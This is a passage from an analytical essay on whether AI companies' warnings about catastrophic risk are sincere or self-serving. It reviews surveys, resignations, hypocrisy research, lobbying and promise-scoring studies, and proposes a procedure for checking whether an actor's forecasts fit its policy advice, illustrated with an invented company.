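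An early record like this is strong evidence of sincerity, because someone who took up the worry to sell AI probably wouldn't have one. If a sincere person has a 50% chance of leaving such a record and an opportunist has a 5% chance, finding one multiplies the odds of sincerity by ten.

Altman also warned early. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from late 2024, describes his later statements. By November 2023 he thought that humanity would not go extinct and that things were going to be great, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. He warned less as OpenAI had more to sell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings helped sell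 AI.

The heads of the largest technology companies also had plenty to sell, and nearly all of them played down the danger of AI. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. At the time, Musk was the only one of them who had said explicitly that AI threatens humanity's existence.

Defenders of the marketing theory can reply that different companies sell to different markets. A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had lobbied to protect open-source AI, while OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, had argued against open release of the most powerful models. Each position suited the business that took it. But if self-interest can explain both warnings and reassurances, we can't tell from a warning alone whether self-interest produced it. The theory needs a prediction that could more easily prove wrong, such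 as more warnings before a share sale and fewer after it. Altman's recent conduct doesn't fit that prediction, since he endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 while ruling out a share sale that year.

Serazio and Lennard can answer Alexander, because their claims are about the warnings' effects and don't depend on executives being insincere. Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", and Lennard makes her argument regardless of what the executives believe, so Amodei's views in 2013 don't refute either of them. Lennard notes that AI shares had fallen in the days around the warnings, which counts against the theory that warnings sell AI, though share prices fall for many reasons. The claim that the warnings distract people from AI's present harms did badly in a direct test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate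 Harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

### Whether people without a stake agree

If company money produced the fear of AI, people without that money should be less afraid. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of whom he says were academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

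The survey is one of a series that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016, and the answers depend on how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one version of the extinction question in the 2023 survey got a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The higher figures for 2024 may partly reflect wording, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different phrasings produce substantially different results in such surveys.

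The average estimate also depends on who answers. People who came to a Harvard event about the danger gave it a 50.5% chance on average before anyone spoke, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. A survey of conference authors is much less selective, but the researchers who reply may still differ from those who don't.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked groups of experts to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and compared the groups' answers.

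| Group | Average agreement that the risks are overstated |
|---|---|
| Industry | 3.57 |
| Academics | 3.27 |
| AI safety researchers | 1.57 |

Industry staff were slightly less worried than academics, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. But only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and fewer than 20 of them worked in industry, so the difference between 3.57 and 3.27 could easily be due to chance.

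The much larger gap is between safety researchers and everyone else. It might reflect motivated reasoning, because safety researchers' careers matter more if the danger is real. It might also reflect knowledge, since Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. Or people who were already worried may have chosen to work on safety. A survey can't separate these explanations, which is why random assignment makes the debating experiments valuable.

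These surveys also help sceptics. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and he was working for Facebook in 2014, when Zuckerberg brought him to a meeting meant to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Many academics without such employers also think the danger is low, so LeCun could have reached his view without his employers' influence.

### What the people who warned gave up

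Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, sorted costly signals about AI into four types, according to when the sender bears the cost. One example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to the comparison. The table applies the four types to more recent cases.

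| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Recent case | Reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | When it breaks a public promise | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready | It dropped the promise, and its IPO still succeeded |
| Sunk cost | At once, with no refund | A resignation that forfeits shares | The person may gain in other ways |
| Instalment cost | Repeatedly, for as long as the policy lasts | Anthropic's 14-day wait | It can end the wait whenever it likes |
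| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover some of the loss | Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Its other research continued |

Resignations are the most useful of these for judging sincerity, because people who resign can't later recover what they gave up. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, posting accusations that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been there four months and would have received his first shares after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he hadn't given up every stake in the industry, but he criticised OpenAI in the same posts.

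Coxon did get attention in return. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports 169 million views within five days and a *Wall Street Journal* interview published 18 minutes before Coxon posted. He clearly wanted publicity, as anyone with a warning would, but he couldn't have counted on so much of it, since another researcher's resignation from Anthropic in February had reached about a million views.

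A resignation is evidence only of what the person who resigned believes. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers who stayed choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public warnings understate their beliefs, which contradicts the marketing theory that they exaggerate.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track. He wrote this about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Warning of danger may help sell a product, but it is hard to see how admitting that no plan is clearly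 on track would help.

### Being sincere about the danger but biased about the remedy

Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear of AI. But a person can sincerely fear a danger and still reason badly about what to do. Anthropic has the most at stake in deciding what to do, because its leaders lose little by believing that AI is dangerous but would lose their company if they concluded that they shouldn't build AI.

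A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with him "much more" than he disagreed. But Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training. In September paddo complained that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing and that his agreement had changed nothing. That criticism is too harsh now that Anthropic has delayed a training run, but the two men still disagree about whether to keep building.

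We can test Amodei's remedy with the same questions that his warnings passed. His 2017 interview shows that he wanted rival developers to cooperate even before he had his own company. The surveys partly support him. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Amodei can cite only those who favour slowing it, since those who favour stopping it disagree with him. We still need an early record of him arguing that having a careful company at the front makes the world safer. If he argued this when he had nothing to gain from it, a critic should worry less that founding Anthropic led him to believe it.

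Coxon's account suggests how such a belief could grow. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Kunda's theory predicts this pattern. Rivals might really be careless, so someone who needs them to be careless can find evidence for it and stop looking. Still, Coxon's account is one person's impression after four months at the company.

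Small biases can add up when an argument has several premises. Suppose the case for building at the front needs four independent premises to be true, and a neutral person would give each a 60% chance. The chance that all four are true is then 13%. The gap between opposing debaters was about seven points, so suppose a supporter of building gives each premise 63.5% and an opponent gives each 56.5%. The supporter then gives the whole case about a 16% chance, and the opponent gives it about 10%. The supporter's estimate is about 60% higher than the opponent's, although they have seen the same evidence and neither has made an obvious mistake.

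If Amodei's reasoning were motivated, we would also expect him to settle nearly every doubtful point in Anthropic's favour, and he hasn't. His positions on state laws and liability could both cost the company money. A critic who suspects bias should therefore name the premise that seems biased.

Campaigners for a pause deserve the same scrutiny, because a pause would make their organisations more important. One way to check them is to see whether they acknowledge evidence that the danger is less urgent. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, when it postponed its date for fully automated coding, even though the change made its own cause look less urgent.

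Experiments suggest that efforts to limit this bias have to start early. Kunda describes studies in which people judged more carefully only if they learned, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their conclusions. Debaters stayed biased even after hearing the other side for an hour. Before a company runs a test, it should therefore publish which result would make it stop, since an internal debate about the result may come too late.

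### What a mismatch says about the forecast

A company's failure to act on its own warning doesn't show that the warning is false. Logicians call the mistake of rejecting a claim because the speaker doesn't act on it *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". For example, a doctor who smokes while telling patients that smoking causes cancer is a hypocrite, but smoking still causes cancer.

Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, argued that hypocrisy can still be indirectly relevant because it may cast doubt on whether a speaker is sincere or competent, or suggest that their advice is too hard to follow. Sincerity and competence matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Anyone can examine a published measurement without trusting the company that produced it, so the company's conduct has no bearing on it. But when an executive says that unreleased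 models frightened the staff, outsiders have only the executive's word, and conduct helps them decide how far to trust it.

Even then, hypocrisy can usually do no more than cancel the testimony. Suppose a listener gives a danger a 30% chance of being real. An honest insider would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so a warning raises the listener's estimate to 63%. If the insider's conduct then persuades the listener that there is an even chance the insider would have warned whether or not the danger was real, the estimate drops to 39%. If the listener becomes certain that the insider would have warned either way, the estimate returns to 30% but falls no lower, because such a warning isn't evidence of safety.

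An insider's conduct can lower our estimate of the danger only if it shows that the insider knows something reassuring. If executives who warned of imminent catastrophe had seen the test results and then signed contracts that made sense only if the danger were remote, those contracts would be some evidence against the danger. Continuing to race isn't such evidence, because a frightened company in a stag hunt would also race if it expected its rivals to.

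Audiences punish hypocrisy whether or not it is logical to do so. *Statements about Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys. Participants read one of 18 randomly assigned descriptions of a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. When the researcher was described as having a large carbon footprint, participants found them much less credible and were less willing to change their own energy use. The effect was large even among people who considered climate change important.

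The participants may have been reasoning soundly. A researcher who flies constantly may know that flying less is harder than it sounds, which is a reason to doubt the advice to fly less but not the climate science. In a 2019 follow-up, the same three researchers found that a large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies a communicator recommended. Communicators who had since cut their emissions regained much of the lost credibility.

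If audiences judge AI executives in the same way, a company that warns of catastrophe while racing to build AI makes people less willing to support the laws it asks for, even if its warning is true. A voluntary measure such as Anthropic's 14-day wait might then do more good by raising the credibility of the company's advice than by delaying dangerous AI.

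## Scoring many statements by a fixed procedure

Audiences punish hypocrisy, so a critic can do a lot of damage with two quotations that clash, and anyone who talks often enough will produce such a pair. An executive who has made 200 public statements about AI has made 19,900 possible pairs. Suppose the executive is consistent, and only one pair in 1,000 looks contradictory because of loose wording or missing context. A critic can then find about 20 such pairs and publish the worst one. An equally consistent executive who has made only 20 statements will probably have produced none.

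An executive whose statements clash ten times as often would have about 200 clashing pairs. Both kinds of speaker would have plenty, so finding one pair doesn't help to tell them apart. The number of pairs does help, but only if the critic also reports how many statements they read.

### ControlAI's collection of contradictions

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, publishes a collection of such pairs called *Artificial Guarantees*. It sets "What They Say" beside "What They Do" for AI companies and their leaders, and dates from January 2025, according to the group's *Projects* page. The table lists four of its entries and what a reader would still need to know to judge each one fairly.

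| What they say | What they do | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years | Lobby against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California | His more favourable view of the bill, SB 1047, after legislators amended it |
| Anthropic: governments should create testing and auditing regimes | Lobby against the testing and auditing proposed in California | Which rules it opposed, and what it wanted instead |
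| Anthropic won't work to advance the state of the art | Release Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saying it "raises the industry bar for intelligence" | Who made the promise, and in what words |
| Altman: the bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Predict that AGI will "change the world much less than we think" | What he meant by AGI |

The third entry is potentially the strongest, because it compares a company's promise with the same company's act. If Anthropic did promise this, the release broke the promise. The last entry is the weakest because it compares two statements, although ControlAI lists the second under "What They Do". The two statements can also both be true, since someone can fear a terrible worst case while expecting a mild outcome.

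ControlAI gives no rule for choosing entries, doesn't say how many statements it read, and prints no replies from the companies. At least two of the entries on Anthropic, and probably three, describe the same lobbying over the California bill SB 1047, which makes one episode look like a pattern. The collection includes no promises that the companies kept. An advocacy group has no duty to collect those, and each entry may still be accurate, but nobody can use the collection to estimate how often a company contradicts itself or to compare companies.

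This kind of collection also favors companies that never warn about AI, because they have no warnings to contradict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked the French company Mistral last of nine AI companies for safety and criticized its leaders for consistently playing down the danger. A search for statements that contradict a company's own warnings would still find none from Mistral.

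The entries are most useful as leads, such as the complaint that Anthropic wanted companies to face fines only after a catastrophe. A critic who wants to learn whether that position is typical of Anthropic has to choose which statements to score before knowing what they contain.

### Comparing private forecasts with public statements

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) applied a fixed rule to the company's own numbers, whereas critics had for years quoted its statements against it. They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and kept every document that projected both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels or other influences on them. This left 12 documents containing 16 projections.

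The researchers counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. When they treated each graph or table as a single projection, ten of 12 passed, or 83%. The result depends this much on what counts as one projection, so there is good reason to decide that in advance or to report both figures, as the researchers did.

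The rule favours vague forecasts, since a projection with wide error bars passes more easily. The study therefore also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67%, close to the 69% average for 18 academic and government models.

Exxon's leaders publicly contradicted the company's own projections. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said "We do not really know" how the climate effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C. Both statements are about the same quantity, so few added assumptions could reconcile them. Tillerson might not have known about the 33-year-old projection, or might have stopped trusting it, but it had circulated widely among Exxon's managers, and the company's later projections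 were also accurate.

Supran and colleagues picked that quotation as an illustration, so on its own it has the same weakness as one of ControlAI's pairs. But two of them had already analysed the company's communications systematically in 2017. They found that its internal documents and scientific papers overwhelmingly acknowledged human-caused warming, while most of Mobil's and ExxonMobil's public communications promoted doubt about it.

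The internal documents are only those that reached public archives, and journalists may have been more likely to publish alarming memos than dull ones. But ExxonMobil runs one of the archives, so it could have added memos that supported the opposite conclusion. The paper discloses that two of the three researchers had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell the companies' shares. A fixed statistical rule limits how much this matters, because a sceptic can apply the rule to the same documents.

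Nobody can yet do the same for an AI company. Exxon's earliest memo in the study dates from 1977, and journalists uncovered the company's documents 38 years later, in 2015. If AI companies' forecasts from 2025 take as long to become public, they will appear in 2063. Exxon's scientists also published projections in journals, whereas AI companies seldom publish the forecasts they use for planning.

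A dated budget assumption, such as the year in which a company expects AI to do most of its research, would be enough for a coherence check. It wouldn't have to be as detailed as Exxon's projections. Court cases and share prospectuses may eventually reveal some of these assumptions. Until then, outsiders can compare AI companies' statements with their actions, but rarely with their private expectations.

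### Grading lobbying and promises

Lobbying leaves more public evidence than private belief does. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* explains how the think tank grades companies on climate policy. By September 2024 the think tank covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations. Its analysts collect up to several hundred pieces of evidence on each one from a fixed list of sources, including company websites, investor calls and submissions to governments. They score each piece from −2 (opposes the policy) to +2 (strongly supports it), and software combines the scores into a figure from 0 to 100. A company above 75 broadly supports policies that fit the Paris climate agreement. Scores below 50 indicate obstruction, with lower scores indicating more of it.

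InfluenceMap gives the most weight to submissions to governments and statements by top managers, and more weight to positions on particular policies than to general ones. A company therefore can't earn a high score just by saying that it cares about the climate. It also can't protect its score by leaving the opposition to its trade association, because InfluenceMap grades the associations too and counts their scores towards their members'. InfluenceMap reports that it has consistently found these associations active and influential. Anyone scoring AI companies should also grade their trade associations, since a company can support a bill in an essay while its association fights it.

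InfluenceMap measures each position against an outside benchmark to keep its own opinions out of the scores. The benchmark is either the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or a government's proposal that industry hasn't already reshaped. AI policy has no equivalent of the IPCC's findings on which measures would keep the danger within an agreed limit, but a coherence check doesn't need one because it can use the actor's own forecast as the benchmark.

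Promises are easier to score, because the company has set the benchmark itself. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments on AI that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company pays people who report flaws in its systems. Working separately, two of them answered every question for every company (480 answers each), using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

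The two scorers gave the same answer 75.6% of the time before discussing their differences. Two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the questions, so the scorers achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. Scorers are likely to disagree about forecasts like "AGI soon" for the same reason.

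They also published every score, which lets readers catch mistakes. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights from theft, but the main text gives 22.9%. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, three scored two thirds, and none got full marks. The average therefore can't be higher than 21%, so the abstract's figure must be the better one.

The study gives credit for any good step, even when the company also does something that undermines it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. This rule makes scores easier to compare, but it hides the kind of conflict that a coherence check is meant to find.

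InfluenceMap and the White House study also treat missing evidence in opposite ways. If a company has evidence on only four of ten equally important questions, and the evidence on three of those four is in its favour, it scores 30% under the White House study's rule, which counts silence as a no. InfluenceMap leaves gaps out and spreads their weight over the remaining evidence, which in this simplified example would give 75%. Counting silence as a no encourages companies to disclose more, but it can't show that a company broke a promise. Leaving silence out is fairer to the company but lets it hide its weak points. The safest course is to report both figures.

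The Future of Life Institute took a third approach, asking seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute also concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Experts can weigh evidence that a yes-or-no question would miss, but they chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts agreed. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute. Companies gain marks for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised. A company that sincerely thinks a ban would be a mistake therefore loses marks on the endorsement, even if it has been consistent.

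| Study | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supran and colleagues | Public claims that contradict the company's own figures | Anything the company never wrote down or released |
| InfluenceMap | General support for a goal combined with lobbying against particular measures | Private lobbying, and what the company believes |
| Wang and colleagues | Promises with no public sign of fulfilment | Conduct that undermines a promise the company has also taken steps to keep |
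| Future of Life Institute | Weak safety practices, even at companies that promised nothing | Whether those practices fit the company's own beliefs |

None of these studies systematically compares an actor's AI timeline with its policy advice.

### Using language models to find unstated premises

Reading hundreds of statements is slow, and they leave out much of what a critic needs. In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025 and since revised), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They first prompted models to summarise what each guest had said about AI's risks. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and premises, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced the final one.

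The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition. They also marked whether the guest had stated it. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts, but left 43% of their value judgements and 32% of their causal claims unstated. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Someone checking coherence will therefore usually find the forecast in the text, but will often have to supply an assumption that connects it to the recommendation.

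The paper also used the models to judge whether one speaker could consistently hold both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion on the same topic. They judged 82% of such pairs incompatible on human extinction, but only 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. So if a critic finds an optimistic and a pessimistic quotation about jobs, the two are probably compatible.

Koçak and colleagues wanted to study disagreements between different people, so they removed the 72 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, which are the pairs a coherence check would start with.

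Two doctoral students tested the extraction on 30 of the summaries. They first wrote out the arguments themselves, then judged the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. After the researchers improved the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200, and neither found anything the models had invented.

That result is encouraging for one part of the process, but the students worked from the summaries, so they couldn't have noticed anything the models had dropped or distorted when summarising the interviews. They also used the same 30 summaries both times, and people may be more willing to approve an argument they are shown than to produce the same one themselves. For the later stages, the paper reports only how often the models agreed with one another, and models that agree can share a mistake. On extinction, DeepSeek's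 and Anthropic's models both found the conflict in the final version 74% of the time, and agreed on its exact location 60% of the time.

A more basic problem is that the models filled in unstated premises by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. This is a sensible way to understand an argument, but a system that does this can't show that an argument fails, because it adds whatever premise the argument needs. It is better suited to drafting the actor's best defence, which people can then judge.

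The researchers also tuned their instructions to one podcast, where guests explain themselves for hours. A lobbying letter gives fewer reasons, so the models' scores would involve more guesswork. Anyone who uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to grade those companies should check whether the grades change when a different company's model does the grading.

### A procedure for checking an actor

The following steps combine the strengths of these studies. Two people could apply them to one actor in a few weeks.

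1. **Fix the sources.** Choose complete sets, such as every submission to a government, every investor call and every signed essay from one year. Publish the list before reading them. If there are too many, pick some at random.
2. **Fix the pairs.** Match each recommendation with the same speaker's latest earlier forecast of the milestone it concerns. Match each relevant act with the recommendation closest to it in subject. If 40 of an executive's 200 statements are recommendations, this gives 40 pairs of forecast and recommendation to judge, not 19,900 from which to choose.
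3. **Hide the names.** Ask someone who won't do any scoring to remove names, products and famous phrases. "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" would give Amodei away. Afterwards, ask the coders, the people who do the scoring, to guess who each speaker was, and report how often they were right.
4. **Write the defence before scoring.** For each pair, write down the most plausible bridging assumptions that would reconcile the two halves, starting with any the actor has stated. A person who sympathises with the actor should do this if possible.
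5. **Score separately.** Two coders apply the threshold, timing and size tests where they fit. They give 2 if the pair fits on assumptions the actor has stated, 1 if it fits only on a plausible assumption the actor hasn't stated, and 0 if they can find none. They record missing evidence as missing. Publish how often they agreed before they discussed their scores, with an adjustment for chance.
6. **Compare the assumptions with one another.** Coherence requires one set of assumptions throughout, so a pair loses its points if its defence contradicts the defence of another pair.
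7. **Invite a reply.** Send the actor the full sheet and print its answer. Change a score only in response to a document or an argument, and show the old score beside the new one.
8. **Score allies too.** Mix in statements from people the critic agrees with, so that the coders don't know whose side they are judging.

Critics should consider motive only after the scores are final, because a coder who has already decided that an actor is lying will find fewer assumptions plausible.

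Even a careful check gives only a rough estimate of the conflict rate. If four of 40 randomly chosen pairs score 0, the rate across all of the actor's pairs could plausibly be from 3% to 24%. That range is narrow enough to tell a mostly coherent actor from a mostly incoherent one, but too wide to rank two companies with similar scores.

### A worked example

Larkfield is an invented AI company. Its chief executive gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to replace the company's research staff within three years, and says that such an AI could cause a catastrophe if it were stolen or misaligned. To keep the example short, Larkfield's sheet has only five pairs. Each of the first four compares the forecast with a different position the company holds. The last compares the company's conduct with its advice that outsiders should test every model before release.

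| Larkfield's position | Best defence | Coders' scores | Score before reply | Score after reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should have to publish their safety tests | Openness helps whenever AI arrives (stated) | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The government should open a testing centre before such AI exists; the centre would take five years | A smaller team could start sooner (unstated) | 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
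| Testing should stay voluntary until the centre opens | Nobody outside the companies could do the tests before then (stated) | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The government should give tax credits for data centres | A rival country would otherwise take the lead (unstated) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Larkfield admits outside testers only after release | Testing first would cost it time that its rivals wouldn't lose (unstated) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

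The coders disagreed about the testing centre. If the median timeline is three years, a centre that takes five years to open has only a 31% chance of opening before the AI arrives. One coder thought a smaller team might start earlier. The other found no sign that Larkfield had considered this, and pointed out that the centre was supposed to open before such AI existed. After discussion, they agreed on a score of 0.

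Larkfield replied with a plan it had given to officials before the chief executive's forecast. The plan described a first team that could begin testing within ten months. Testing that starts by then has an 82% chance of being early enough, so the coders raised that score to 2. But Larkfield had defended voluntary testing by saying that nobody outside the companies could do the tests until the centre opened, and its own plan showed that a team could do them more than four years earlier. The coders therefore lowered that pair's score from 2 to 0.

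Larkfield scored six out of ten both before and after its reply, although the problem was with a different position afterward. Publishing only the total would hide the most useful result, so the verdict should give a grade and name the pair that failed.

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | Every pair scores 2 |
| B | Every pair scores at least 1 |
| C | Some pairs score 0, but no more than a quarter |
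| D | More than a quarter of the pairs score 0 |

Larkfield gets a C. Its advice mostly fits its forecast, though two of its positions depend on assumptions that it should state publicly. Its opposition to compulsory testing doesn't fit the forecast, and Larkfield could fix this by supporting a law that takes effect when the first team is ready.

Suppose a campaign group the critic admires has the same three-year median. It wants a treaty in force before such AI exists and expects negotiations to take six years. The treaty has a 25% chance of being in time, which is lower than the testing centre's chance before Larkfield replied. If the group proposes nothing for the years in between, and the coders can find no plausible assumption that would justify this, the treaty also scores 0. It scores 2 if the group has already called for a pause while governments negotiate and explained why they would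 agree to pause before they have a treaty.
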